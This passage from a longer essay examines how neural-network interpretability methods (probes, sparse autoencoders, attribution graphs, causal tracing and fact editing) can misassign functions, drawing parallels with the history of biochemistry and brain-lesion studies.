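The old error therefore takes a new form. Buchner did not know that there were intermediates, but a network researcher has all of them and must work out which quantities they represent. She cannot do this by making more recordings of the same kind. If she gets it wrong, she may make the conceptual error of assigning a function to a neuron or direction that does not perform it.

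### Information that a network holds and information it uses

A probe is one of the small programs that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, for instance, a researcher runs the network on thousands of sentences whose subjects she knows to be singular or plural, and saves the activation vector $h$ from one layer each time. She then adjusts a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ until

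$$w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the layer contains information about number.

Hu and colleagues' warning that a network may not use such information rests partly on two studies from 2021. In one, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as tense could not help with the answer. Probes could still detect the property, but much of what they read came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text.

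Yanai Elazar and colleagues trained a probe to detect a property, such as part of speech, in BERT's activations. They deleted the direction the probe found and repeated this until no such probe could detect the property. They then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting missing words and compared this with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property did not reliably predict how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

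The deletion test can exaggerate a property's importance if the deleted direction also carries other information that tends to accompany the property. The deletion can also be incomplete if the network holds the property in a more complicated form than a simple probe can detect. The researcher can look for both problems by trying a different deletion.

A more elaborate probe can be more misleading. The starting vectors of a text contain all its words, so a powerful enough probe could work out the grammar from them before the network has done anything. The probe would then be doing the calculation that the researcher was trying to locate in the network. Biochemists ran a similar risk when they used the products of sugar and alkali as a guide to yeast, because those experiments showed what a chemist can make from sugar, not what yeast makes. Researchers usually prefer simple probes because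 of this risk. But even a simple probe can find only the properties that somebody thought to look for, and nobody has a full list of them.

### How a sparse autoencoder proposes features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features without choosing the properties in advance. They hope that a network represents many more properties than its vectors have numbers, an arrangement called superposition, and that only a few properties are relevant to any one token. If so, each vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and a program may be able to recover the list.

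Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard method. The researcher first runs the model on a large collection of text and saves the vector $x$ at one place in the network for every token. She then trains an encoder, which turns $x$ into a longer list of numbers $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the original vector from $f$:

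$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the numbers in $f$ from being negative and sets most of them to zero. Each number in $f$ is the strength of one candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Training reduces the total

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

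where the first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the vector, and $S(f)$ is a penalty that is larger when more features are active. The researcher chooses $\lambda$, which sets how much accuracy she will give up to have fewer active features. She also chooses the length of $f$, called the dictionary size.

A person or another language model has to name the program's features by looking at the texts on which each one is most active. If a feature responds to mentions of Texas and to little else, the researcher may call it a Texas feature. Like a probe, the feature shows only that the information is present.

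The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the difference can greatly affect the model's performance. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the rebuilt ones, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The recorded activations contained all the information responsible for that difference, but the autoencoder's features did not capture it.

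*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out another limit. Without further assumptions, reconstructing the activations cannot reliably separate two features that always appear together, because one combined feature reconstructs the activations equally well. A chemist can sometimes separate two compounds that always occur together in nature by their different boiling points. A network researcher can try to write texts that contain one property without the other, but only if she already suspects that there are two.

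### Features that change with dictionary size

If autoencoders uncovered a fixed set of features, a larger dictionary would add the missing ones without changing the others. Leask and colleagues tested this by adding features from larger autoencoders to smaller ones, using eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. If the smaller autoencoder then reconstructed the activations more accurately, the added feature had supplied information it lacked, and if it reconstructed them less accurately, the feature duplicated something already there.

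The larger dictionaries contained features that the smaller ones lacked, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete, as researchers had expected. But many features in the larger dictionaries were new versions of old ones. Some were narrower. In an earlier study, for example, one feature for a way of encoding data as text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Others resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once, as if the autoencoder had merged them.

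Merging occurs because it can lower the training penalty. Suppose a network represents three colors and three shapes. An autoencoder with six features can use one for each color and each shape, so a blue square activates two features. An autoencoder with nine features can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. If both reconstruct the vector perfectly and the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature, the total loss is $2\lambda$ with six features and $\lambda$ with nine. Training therefore favors the combinations, even if the network itself handles color and shape separately.

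This can cause a localization error. Suppose a researcher uses the larger dictionary to look for where the network represents blue. She may find the blue-square feature, remove it, and see that the network still recognizes blue circles. She might conclude that blue has several locations or backups. But the network may have had only one direction for blue, which her dictionary divided into three features.

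To see whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts including scientists, Germany and famous people. They concluded that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits their task, but were unsure whether a single correct set of features exists.

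Chemists also describe matter at more than one level, and pyruvic acid is still a useful category even though it consists of atoms. But features are less stable than compounds. A biochemist with a finer instrument may discover new compounds, but the pyruvic acid she has already isolated remains pyruvic acid. Features can change even when the dictionary size stays the same. Hu and colleagues report that separately trained autoencoders often find different individual features, although together the features cover much the same set of directions. Researchers have also found interpretable features in networks with random weights. A finding about the shared set of directions is therefore safer than one about any single feature.

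### Decomposing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, start from the weights instead of the activations. They treat all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$ and split it into components $P_c$ of the same length:

$$\theta^* = \sum_{c} P_c$$

Each component is a partial set of weights that can span many neurons and layers. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue in one such component. If so, a researcher could delete that component without changing the network's answers about anything else.

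Any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so Braun and colleagues add two more requirements. For each input, as few components as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output, and each component should be as simple as possible. The program estimates how much each component matters to the output on a given input. It then runs the network with only the most important components and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original. A further penalty discourages components that involve more layers or directions than necessary.

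The method avoids one weakness of autoencoders because its components have to add up to the real weights, so little should be left over. Each component also performs part of the network's computation, whereas a feature found in an activation may be present without being used. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms with small errors. One of the networks computed more functions than it had neurons, so inspecting its neurons one by one would be misleading.

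They also found that it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to the settings they chose. Later in 2025, three of them published a more stable version that needs less computation, but they tested that on small networks too. The approach still assumes that the best description is the one with the fewest and simplest active parts. That assumption is sensible, but it comes from the researcher and not from training, which rewarded the network for accurate outputs whether or not its mechanisms were easy to separate.

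### Attribution graphs and their error terms

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which came closer to the biochemists' goal of a map of intermediates. Each graph covers a single prompt and shows which features contributed to which other features and to the answer.

To draw such a graph, they first trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to imitate the model's blocks of neurons. It takes the input to each block and predicts the output using features that are mostly inactive. They then substituted these features for the neurons, ran the prompt, and calculated how much each active feature added to each later one. For the prompt about Dallas, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed features for Texas and for state capitals leading to "Austin". To test whether the model used the intermediate, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California,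 and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

When the researchers ran the substitute model by itself, its most likely next token matched the original model's only about half of the time. To make a graph match the original on a particular prompt, they therefore add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real neurons' output and the output predicted from the features. The graph shows how an error term influences later features, but not what caused it. The graphs also take as given which tokens each attention head attends to, so they do not explain why the model moved information from one token to another. The researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

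An error term is like an unseen chemical step because something happens there that the map cannot explain. But a researcher knows the error term's exact size, layer and values, while Buchner had no such warning. If the error terms contribute a large part of the answer, she can decline to draw a conclusion, or train a better substitute and check whether the features in question still appear. She would make a conceptual error if she treated the graph as a complete account just because the visible features suggest a plausible explanation.

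### Intermediates outside the network

Even a perfect map of a network's activations can omit steps when the model works as an agent. An agent writes out its reasoning, runs programs, searches the web and saves notes, and later uses the results. Some of its intermediates are therefore in text or files, and other software may have produced them.

Written reasoning is in one respect easier to study than activations, because a researcher can read a line that names Texas without using a probe. But as with activations, the presence of information doesn't show that the model uses it. The model may write a step and reach its answer another way. To test this, the researcher can change "Texas" to "California" in the written reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still answers "Austin".

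Tools raise a different problem because they can do the computation outside the network. If an agent adds up 4,000 invoices by writing a short program, the addition takes place in the computer that runs the program. A researcher who examines only the language model may find attention heads that carry the correct total into the final report and conclude that the system adds there. She would be repeating Liebig's mistake about the iron in blood, which delivers oxygen but does not burn food.

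She can avoid this by recording every file, tool call and reply alongside the activations. Without that record, she lacks complete access to the system that did the work, even if she has every weight of the model. The run is also harder to repeat exactly, because a web page may have changed by the time she runs the agent again. If she has saved the original replies, she can repeat the run by feeding them back to the model. Otherwise, she is missing one of the intermediates, much as Buchner was.

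## Functions wrongly defined before they are located

Some conceptual errors begin before anyone examines the system, because the investigator is looking for a function the system does not have. Others come from the rule they use to assign functions to parts.

### Gall's list of faculties

Around 1800, the Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall proposed that the brain is a collection of separate organs, one for each mental faculty. He believed that a strong faculty has a large organ, that the skull bulges over it, and that he could therefore read a person's character from the shape of the head. His list had 27 faculties, including pride, love of offspring, a talent for poetry and an instinct to kill. Elimari and Lafargue credit this theory, later known as phrenology, with laying the foundation for the view that each mental function has its own territory in the cortex. Its chief opponent was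 Flourens, the physiologist who sliced away the brains of pigeons.

Gall was wrong partly because he could not look inside a living head, and the outside of the skull is a poor guide to the shape of the brain. A perfect scanner would have shown him that the bumps on the skull did not match the brain beneath them.

But he could then have given up the bumps and kept the faculties. If he had divided the cortex into 100 patches and compared the size of each with the strength of each faculty, he would have had 2,700 pairs to check. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 135 of them would have looked related by chance alone. A stricter threshold would remove most of these, but even a real correlation would not show that the faculty exists. If killers do have less tissue in some patch, that patch might help people control their impulses in general, including when they eat or spend money. "An instinct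 to kill" describes what some people have done, and a soldier, a poisoner and a drunk in a fight may have done it for different reasons.

If the scanner had also recorded the activity of every cell, Gall would have found plenty of activity in anyone writing a poem. He would have had to scan the same person writing a letter to discover that little of it was specific to poetry. The scanner would have made this comparison easy, but he would not have thought to make it unless he already doubted his category. Phrenologists had little reason to doubt their categories, because they could explain away almost any exception. If a gentle man had a large organ for killing, they could say that an equally large organ for kindness held it in check.

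Neuroscientists still have not agreed on a list of brain functions. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues used stroke lesions to map 590 functions onto the brain's wiring, but they also argue that the classification of brain functions needs revision. In *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, Genon and colleagues (2018) suggest reversing Gall's procedure by starting with a region, treating its functions as unknown, and collecting evidence about it from a wide range of tasks. Researchers would then not need the right list of faculties at the start, though they would still depend on somebody's choice of tasks.

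### From a missing behavior to a function

Even with a sensible list of functions, an investigator can wrongly conclude that a part performs whatever behavior stops without it. Many researchers studying brain damage have come close to this. Genon and colleagues give the example of H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed most of his hippocampus and some tissue around it. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. This is reasonable if nothing else was wrong with his brain, but it leaves open what the role is.

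The British psychologist Richard Gregory illustrated this with a radio, an example he repeated in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006. A radio may start to howl when someone removes a part, but this does not mean that the part was a howl suppressor. Gregory explained that removing the part creates a different machine, in which each remaining part works under new conditions. For example, the missing part might have limited how strongly the radio amplifies its signal. Without it, a little of the output leaks back to the input and grows on every pass until the radio howls. A designer may occasionally add a part specifically to prevent howling, and the label would then be correct, but the howl alone is not enough to tell whether the missing part was of this kind.

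Gregory thought the phrenologists were very broadly right that the brain has specialized areas, but he objected to working out what each area does by removing it. He added that brain scans raise the same problem, because an area that becomes active during a task is still interacting with all the others.

In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to parts of the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station beneath it, and tracked how the loss of activity spread along the connections. They then tested each kind of inference that researchers had used to assign functions from lesions, and found that every kind readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

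These included double dissociation, which many neuropsychologists regard as especially strong evidence. In a double dissociation, damage to one area impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a second area does the reverse. It is tempting to conclude that each area performs the ability that disappeared with it. But suppose two areas both contribute to naming objects and to recognizing faces, and each ability needs a total signal of at least 3:

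| | Signal for naming | Signal for faces |
|---|---|---|
| From area 1 | 3 | 1 |
| From area 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both areas intact | 4 (works) | 4 (works) |
| Area 1 removed | 1 (fails) | 3 (works) |
| Area 2 removed | 3 (works) | 1 (fails) |

The lesions give a perfect double dissociation, although both areas contribute to both abilities. One can correctly infer from the dissociation that the areas differ, but not that area 1 has nothing to do with faces.

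*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies by arguing that they have mainly served to identify the component operations of mental abilities, and that many neuropsychologists cared little where the damage was. Researchers can learn from patients that recognizing a word and pronouncing it are separable operations without locating either in the brain. This defense is fair, but it gives up the claim that lesion studies show where those operations occur.

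Some lesions restore an ability. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) describes the Sprague effect in cats. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs a cat's vision, and later damage to the superior colliculus on the other side can partly restore it. *Models of paradoxical lesion effects and rules of inference* (Young and colleagues, 1999) had already contrasted such cases with the accepted rules for inferring function from lesions. Someone who followed those rules would have to call the colliculus a suppressor of vision, although animals use it to direct their eyes.

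Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly, researchers can infer what each region contributes only if they know how the brain performs with every combination of regions intact or damaged. They then imagine adding the regions one at a time, and average the difference each region makes over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a profit among partners. Here are some hypothetical scores for a cat:

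| Working parts | Vision score |
|---|---|
| Cortex and colliculus | 10 |
| Cortex only | 8 |
| Colliculus only | 0 |
| Neither | 6 |

There are two possible orders, so the values are

$$\text{cortex} = \frac{(8-6)+(10-0)}{2} = 6, \qquad \text{colliculus} = \frac{(0-6)+(10-8)}{2} = -2$$

Removing the colliculus from a healthy cat lowers the score by 2, so the colliculus looks mildly helpful, but its average contribution (its Shapley value) is negative. Both numbers are correct because the colliculus helps when the cortex is intact and does harm when it is not. Reporting only the average loses this information.

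Access greatly improves how well anyone can use this method. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 possible combinations of damage. They had 148 stroke patients, split about evenly between left and right hemisphere damage, so a program had to predict the scores for most of the combinations. A network researcher could test all 256 combinations of eight components. But her eight resulting numbers would still measure only how much each component matters to a behavior she chose, not what operation it carries out.

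Young and colleagues found a better way to reason. In a simple network that reproduced the cats' loss and recovery, they obtained detailed and reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions. To do this, they had to clarify what they meant by a function and express it mathematically. They also needed to know the connections, though they thought this knowledge was not enough by itself.

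### A microprocessor with every transistor visible

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) comes closest to directly testing whether perfect data would prevent these errors. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the 1970s Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors are connected. A simulation built from these connections gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Electrical engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check the results of each method.

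They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviors. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling 1,560 others stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered to some of the games but not all, including some that mattered to only one.

By the usual rule, a transistor that is necessary only for *Donkey Kong* is a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion grossly misleading, because transistors carry out simple operations such as parts of an addition. In an invented example, *Donkey Kong* adds 8 and 8 as it starts, while the other two games add only 5 and 2. In binary, 5 plus 2 is 0101 + 0010 = 0111, with nothing to carry, but 8 plus 8 is 1000 + 1000 = 10000, which carries a 1 out of the fourth column. A transistor that passes on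 this carry is therefore necessary for *Donkey Kong* and irrelevant to the other games. It would be just as necessary for a program that adds up a grocery bill, and it would no longer be necessary for *Donkey Kong* if a programmer rewrote the game to avoid that sum.

The other methods did little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the five examples Jonas and Kording show has a direct role in setting it. A statistical test of how parts of the chip influence each other found some real influences but missed an obvious one. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These matches were real but did not show how the chip processes information.

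It is debatable how far the methods are to blame for these failures. Jonas and Kording concede that games are a poor choice of behavior, because starting one uses many different operations. They suggest that the lesions might have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. They add that neuroscientists can rarely isolate one operation in a brain. This explains why Jonas and Kording tested complicated behavior but does not justify it, since a chip can be programmed to repeat one operation.

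A chip also runs software that is stored elsewhere. What makes *Donkey Kong* different from *Space Invaders* is in the game cartridge, so no search of the processor could have found it. A trained network, by contrast, stores both its general operations and what it has learned about particular subjects in its weights, so a component that matters to only one subject could really be specific to that subject. This difference makes the experiment weaker evidence about networks than it first appears.

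Disabling several transistors together would also have revealed more. Some of the 1,565 that seemed not to matter may substitute for one another, but testing every pair would take 1,223,830 experiments. Jonas and Kording considered removing larger pieces, such as an entire graphics chip, but they expected this to separate functions only roughly and did not think the result would count as understanding.

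A better design would therefore have prevented much of the failure. An experimenter who had never heard of an adder could run thousands of short programs and group the transistors whose removal breaks the same programs. Many parts of the adder would probably end up together, because programs that add need them and programs that only copy data do not. The label "*Donkey Kong* transistor", however, is a conceptual error, since it comes from treating a game as something that one part of a processor could do. Lack of access caused none of the experimenters' mistakes. They already knew how the chip works, so nobody was in danger of believing the label. Their experiment shows that the rule fails on perfect data, but not how often careful people would follow it.

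### Where a language model keeps a fact

Interpretability researchers faced a similar question without knowing the answer in advance. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They developed a form of activation patching called causal tracing, which uses three runs of the model:

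1. The model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researcher saves every activation.
2. It reads the same text with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", and usually gets the answer wrong.
3. It repeats the noisy run, but the researcher restores one saved activation. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" is that activation's effect.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the blocks of ordinary neurons in the middle layers had effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the middle blocks retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes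 its name.

To test this, they changed a fact by editing one block's weights. They treated a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that turns a key $k$, which identifies the subject, into a value $v$, which holds information about it. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they found a value $v_*$ that leads to "Paris" and set

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

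Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other memories small.

After edits with the method, called ROME, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer to the old one in 100.0 percent of cases, and in 96.4 percent when the question was reworded. Edits worked best at roughly the layers and tokens that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took these results as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

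In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing results for individual facts predict where edits to those facts succeed. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already produced correctly. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

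These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But they found much the same with other editing methods and other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added about 3 in the task designed to resemble tracing most closely, in which an edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise.

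Hase and colleagues concluded that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing locates information about the fact during a normal run, while editing tests where a change can alter the answer. These locations can differ, possibly because every layer adds to the same running sum, the residual stream. An edit in layer 6 may add enough in favor of "Paris" to outweigh what layers 16 to 20 add in favor of "Seattle", so the edit succeeds even if the original information is still in those later layers.

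*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes an even clearer case, involving truthfulness. An earlier method used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B, and made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. The same method worked much less well when Wang and Veitch applied it to 16 random heads, which seems to confirm the location. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as training that could change every layer. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time, and five were each enough on their own, although probes had not picked out any of the five.

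Training an edit to a head may add the information that the researcher thinks she found there. If so, a successful edit shows that later layers respond to the head's output, but it doesn't show that the head was involved in truthfulness before the edit. The random heads seemed to be a good control in the original test, but edits to them failed only because the fixed vectors were a poor way to use those heads.

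In reply, Guo, Syed and colleagues defend localization in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) by dividing factual recall into two steps. In the lookup step, early and middle blocks add, for example, an athlete's sport to the vector for his name. Later components then turn that information into an answer, which is the extraction step. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to pick out extraction, because many facts share it. An edit there may hide the old fact without removing it.

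They edited three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to change the sport each model gave for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained each model on the true sports of half of the edited athletes and tested it on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63 percent of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but about 20 percent after edits to the lookup step. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. Their advantage was smaller when the researchers edited every athlete in a sport at once, and retraining was a useful test in only one of the tasks. Still, these results suggest that Hase and colleagues had refuted only a claim about one way of locating facts, and not the broader idea that location matters for editing.

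A fact may itself be a poor unit. Meng and colleagues note that their edits work in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so a researcher has to edit both. Most people would count these as one fact, but they are apparently not a single unit in the model. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that research on editing concentrates on facts because they are easy to state, change and score. Starting a video game was a convenient behavior to study for much the same reasons. The paper also points out that the patterns found for facts may not hold for other things a model learns.

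### Location mistaken for explanation

In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) think the trouble with fact editing began when researchers treated a location as an explanation. Many studies find a component that affects a behavior without specifying what operation it performs or how the operations together produce the output. Vilas and colleagues suggest that this gap allowed researchers to give the middle blocks the wrong role. If researchers had first worked out the steps of recalling a fact, the edits might have had the predicted results.

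Vilas and colleagues support this with the history of research on speech. Neuroscientists had long known which parts of the brain help process speech, as Broca's patients had led people to expect. But they came to understand each part's contribution better only after proposing a sequence of computational steps and looking for those steps in the brain. Vilas and colleagues recommend studying a system at three levels at once: what it does and why, what procedure it follows, and which components carry out that procedure. Findings at one level then limit the possible answers at the others.

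Guo and colleagues' experiments are some evidence for this advice, because they began with a proposed sequence of steps and produced more robust edits. But researchers who follow the advice can still start with the wrong steps. Neuberg and Kerb's detailed sequence for fermentation wrongly included methylglyoxal as an intermediate. Vilas and colleagues also criticize the alternative of describing a system's smallest parts thoroughly and hoping that the right functions emerge. People who do this also rely on assumptions, and unstated assumptions are harder to check.

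### Whether access exposes bad categories sooner

Defenders of complete access can accept that perfect data do not directly correct a bad concept, but they have a good argument that quick, easy experiments reveal its failures much sooner. Someone who can run a thousand tests in an afternoon will find results that do not fit the concept, including ones that a physiologist with six dogs would never see.

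Access to language models' internals clearly helped researchers test a claim about where facts are stored. Hase and colleagues challenged Meng and colleagues' paper about a year after it was published, using the same collection of facts and the same editing method. They could edit each of 652 facts at nine different layers, starting from an undamaged copy of the model every time, and no one could do anything similar with an animal's memories. Biochemists kept methylglyoxal in their scheme of fermentation for about 20 years, though the comparison is rough because far more people now work on language models than worked on yeast.

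However, experiments that are easy to run can also support a bad category. A researcher who searches 1,024 heads for those responsible for truthfulness will always find some that score higher than the rest. If she then tests only those heads, using only the edit that first singled them out, she can keep getting encouraging results however often she repeats the experiment. Wang and Veitch reached a different conclusion because they checked whether other heads would do as well when each was given the best edit available for it.

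Researchers also sometimes keep using a method after results cast doubt on it. By 2026, *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for exploring how models store facts, had again raised doubts about causal tracing. It traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 for a prompt containing "is in the middle of", to layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 for a third wording. Yet *Moir*, an editing method published the same month, relies on causal tracing to justify its choice of seven neighboring layers in each model, and takes the tracing results as a sign that facts are highly localized. In October 2026, *EngramEdit* still described tracing as a way to identify the layer to edit, or to motivate a fixed choice of layer.

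Hase and colleagues showed that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit for an individual fact, but its average over many facts may still point to a suitable range of layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found this in models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing and editing results both pointed to the early to middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The two ranges did not match exactly, so Park and Jo tried edits at different layers and chose the ones that worked best. Researchers who choose layers this way don't need tracing, and they don't have to decide whether the fact is stored there.

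People can accommodate an anomaly in this way when their method works well enough without a correct explanation. ROME's edits succeed at almost any layer, so an engineer who wants to change a model's answer loses little by being wrong about where the old one is. The same mistake is serious for someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge, because the knowledge may return after a little retraining. A recovery rate of 63 percent gives that person reason to reconsider what they have located.

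An anomaly is also easier to explain away if the original claim was vague. Someone who believes that facts have locations can explain the three layers for the Eiffel Tower by saying that the model keeps three copies. Phrenologists defended their organs in a similar way. But her explanation can be tested if she states it precisely. If each wording relies on its own copy, removing the tower's location from layer 12 should affect the second wording much more than the others. If all three answers change equally, the layers are not separate stores, and the differences between the traces have more to do with the prompts than with where the fact is. With complete access, the test would take minutes. As Hu and colleagues advise, she should say beforehand which result would count against her claim, because afterward she could easily decide that the copies are connected.

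## Whether a complete record picks out one location

Even if a researcher chooses a sensible function and states her claim precisely, several different parts of the network may pass her test. More recordings will help her choose among them only if the recordings would differ depending on which part performs the function. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could, in principle, determine its value. If two people always step onto a scale together, their separate weights are not identifiable, however often they repeat the measurement.

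Méloux, Portet and colleagues applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). An explanation is identifiable if the evidence and the criteria of success allow only one explanation. A weak criterion can allow several explanations even when the evidence is complete. For instance, most people can live with one kidney, so if a doctor asks only which kidneys are enough to keep a patient alive, the left kidney, the right kidney and the pair are all correct answers.

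### Two units that can each do the job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through one of the smallest possible networks with this problem. The input is 0 or 1, and two units each copy it. The output is 1 if at least one unit is 1, so the network repeats its input. The output stays correct if a researcher sets either unit to zero, but it is always 0 if she sets both to zero.

Suppose she now uses a common test for possible circuits, setting every unit outside the circuit to zero and checking whether the output still matches the full network's. Each of the two units passes by itself, and so does the pair. If she prefers the smallest circuit, she can discard the pair, but the two single units are still tied. No rule that treats them alike can break the tie, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

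She knows what both units do on both possible inputs, so she is not missing any data. If she reports that the first unit is *the* place where the network copies its input, she makes a conceptual error, because her test supports the second unit equally well.

She can do better by asking what each circuit predicts about interventions. If the circuit consists of the first unit alone, then changing the second unit should make no difference. With an input of 0, the predictions are as follows:

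| | Output when the first unit is set to 1 | Output when the second unit is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit with the first unit only | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with the second unit only | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both units | 1 | 1 |
| Full network | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units predicts both results, so the explanation is now identifiable. Extra tests of this kind can remove explanations that had a perfect score, but they can never add any. A researcher with complete access can run any of them, but it is hard to know which to run, because in a large network one pathway may be able to replace another only on certain inputs, and she may not know which ones.

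### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux and colleagues searched for all the explanations of a network small enough to examine completely. They trained it on XOR, a task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections. They had complete access and could enumerate every circuit, so incomplete access could not cause errors.

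They first tested each candidate circuit by deleting the rest of the network and running what remained, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

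The same set of activations can support two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", the neuron computes OR, because it is on whenever at least one input is 1. If she counts only 2 as "on", it computes AND. An interpretation must also fit what later neurons do, which rules out some interpretations, but hundreds per circuit remained.

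Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps. XOR can be computed in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for each of the two input combinations that should give 1. To test whether a group of neurons carried out a step, they used activation patching and checked whether the output changed as it should if they did. They tried two algorithms and found that 159 ways of matching steps to neurons passed this test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

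This second search is more worrying because it relied on interventions like those that settled the two-unit example. The number of circuits is easier to discount, since Méloux and colleagues did not require the 85 circuits to be as small as possible, and some may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But they also found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different account.

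When the researchers increased the width of each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match. The true numbers of interpretations are higher, because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

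Training a network on several tasks at once had the opposite effect. In networks with three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of tasks increased to about four, perhaps because the networks had less spare capacity. A language model has far more neurons than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would dominate.

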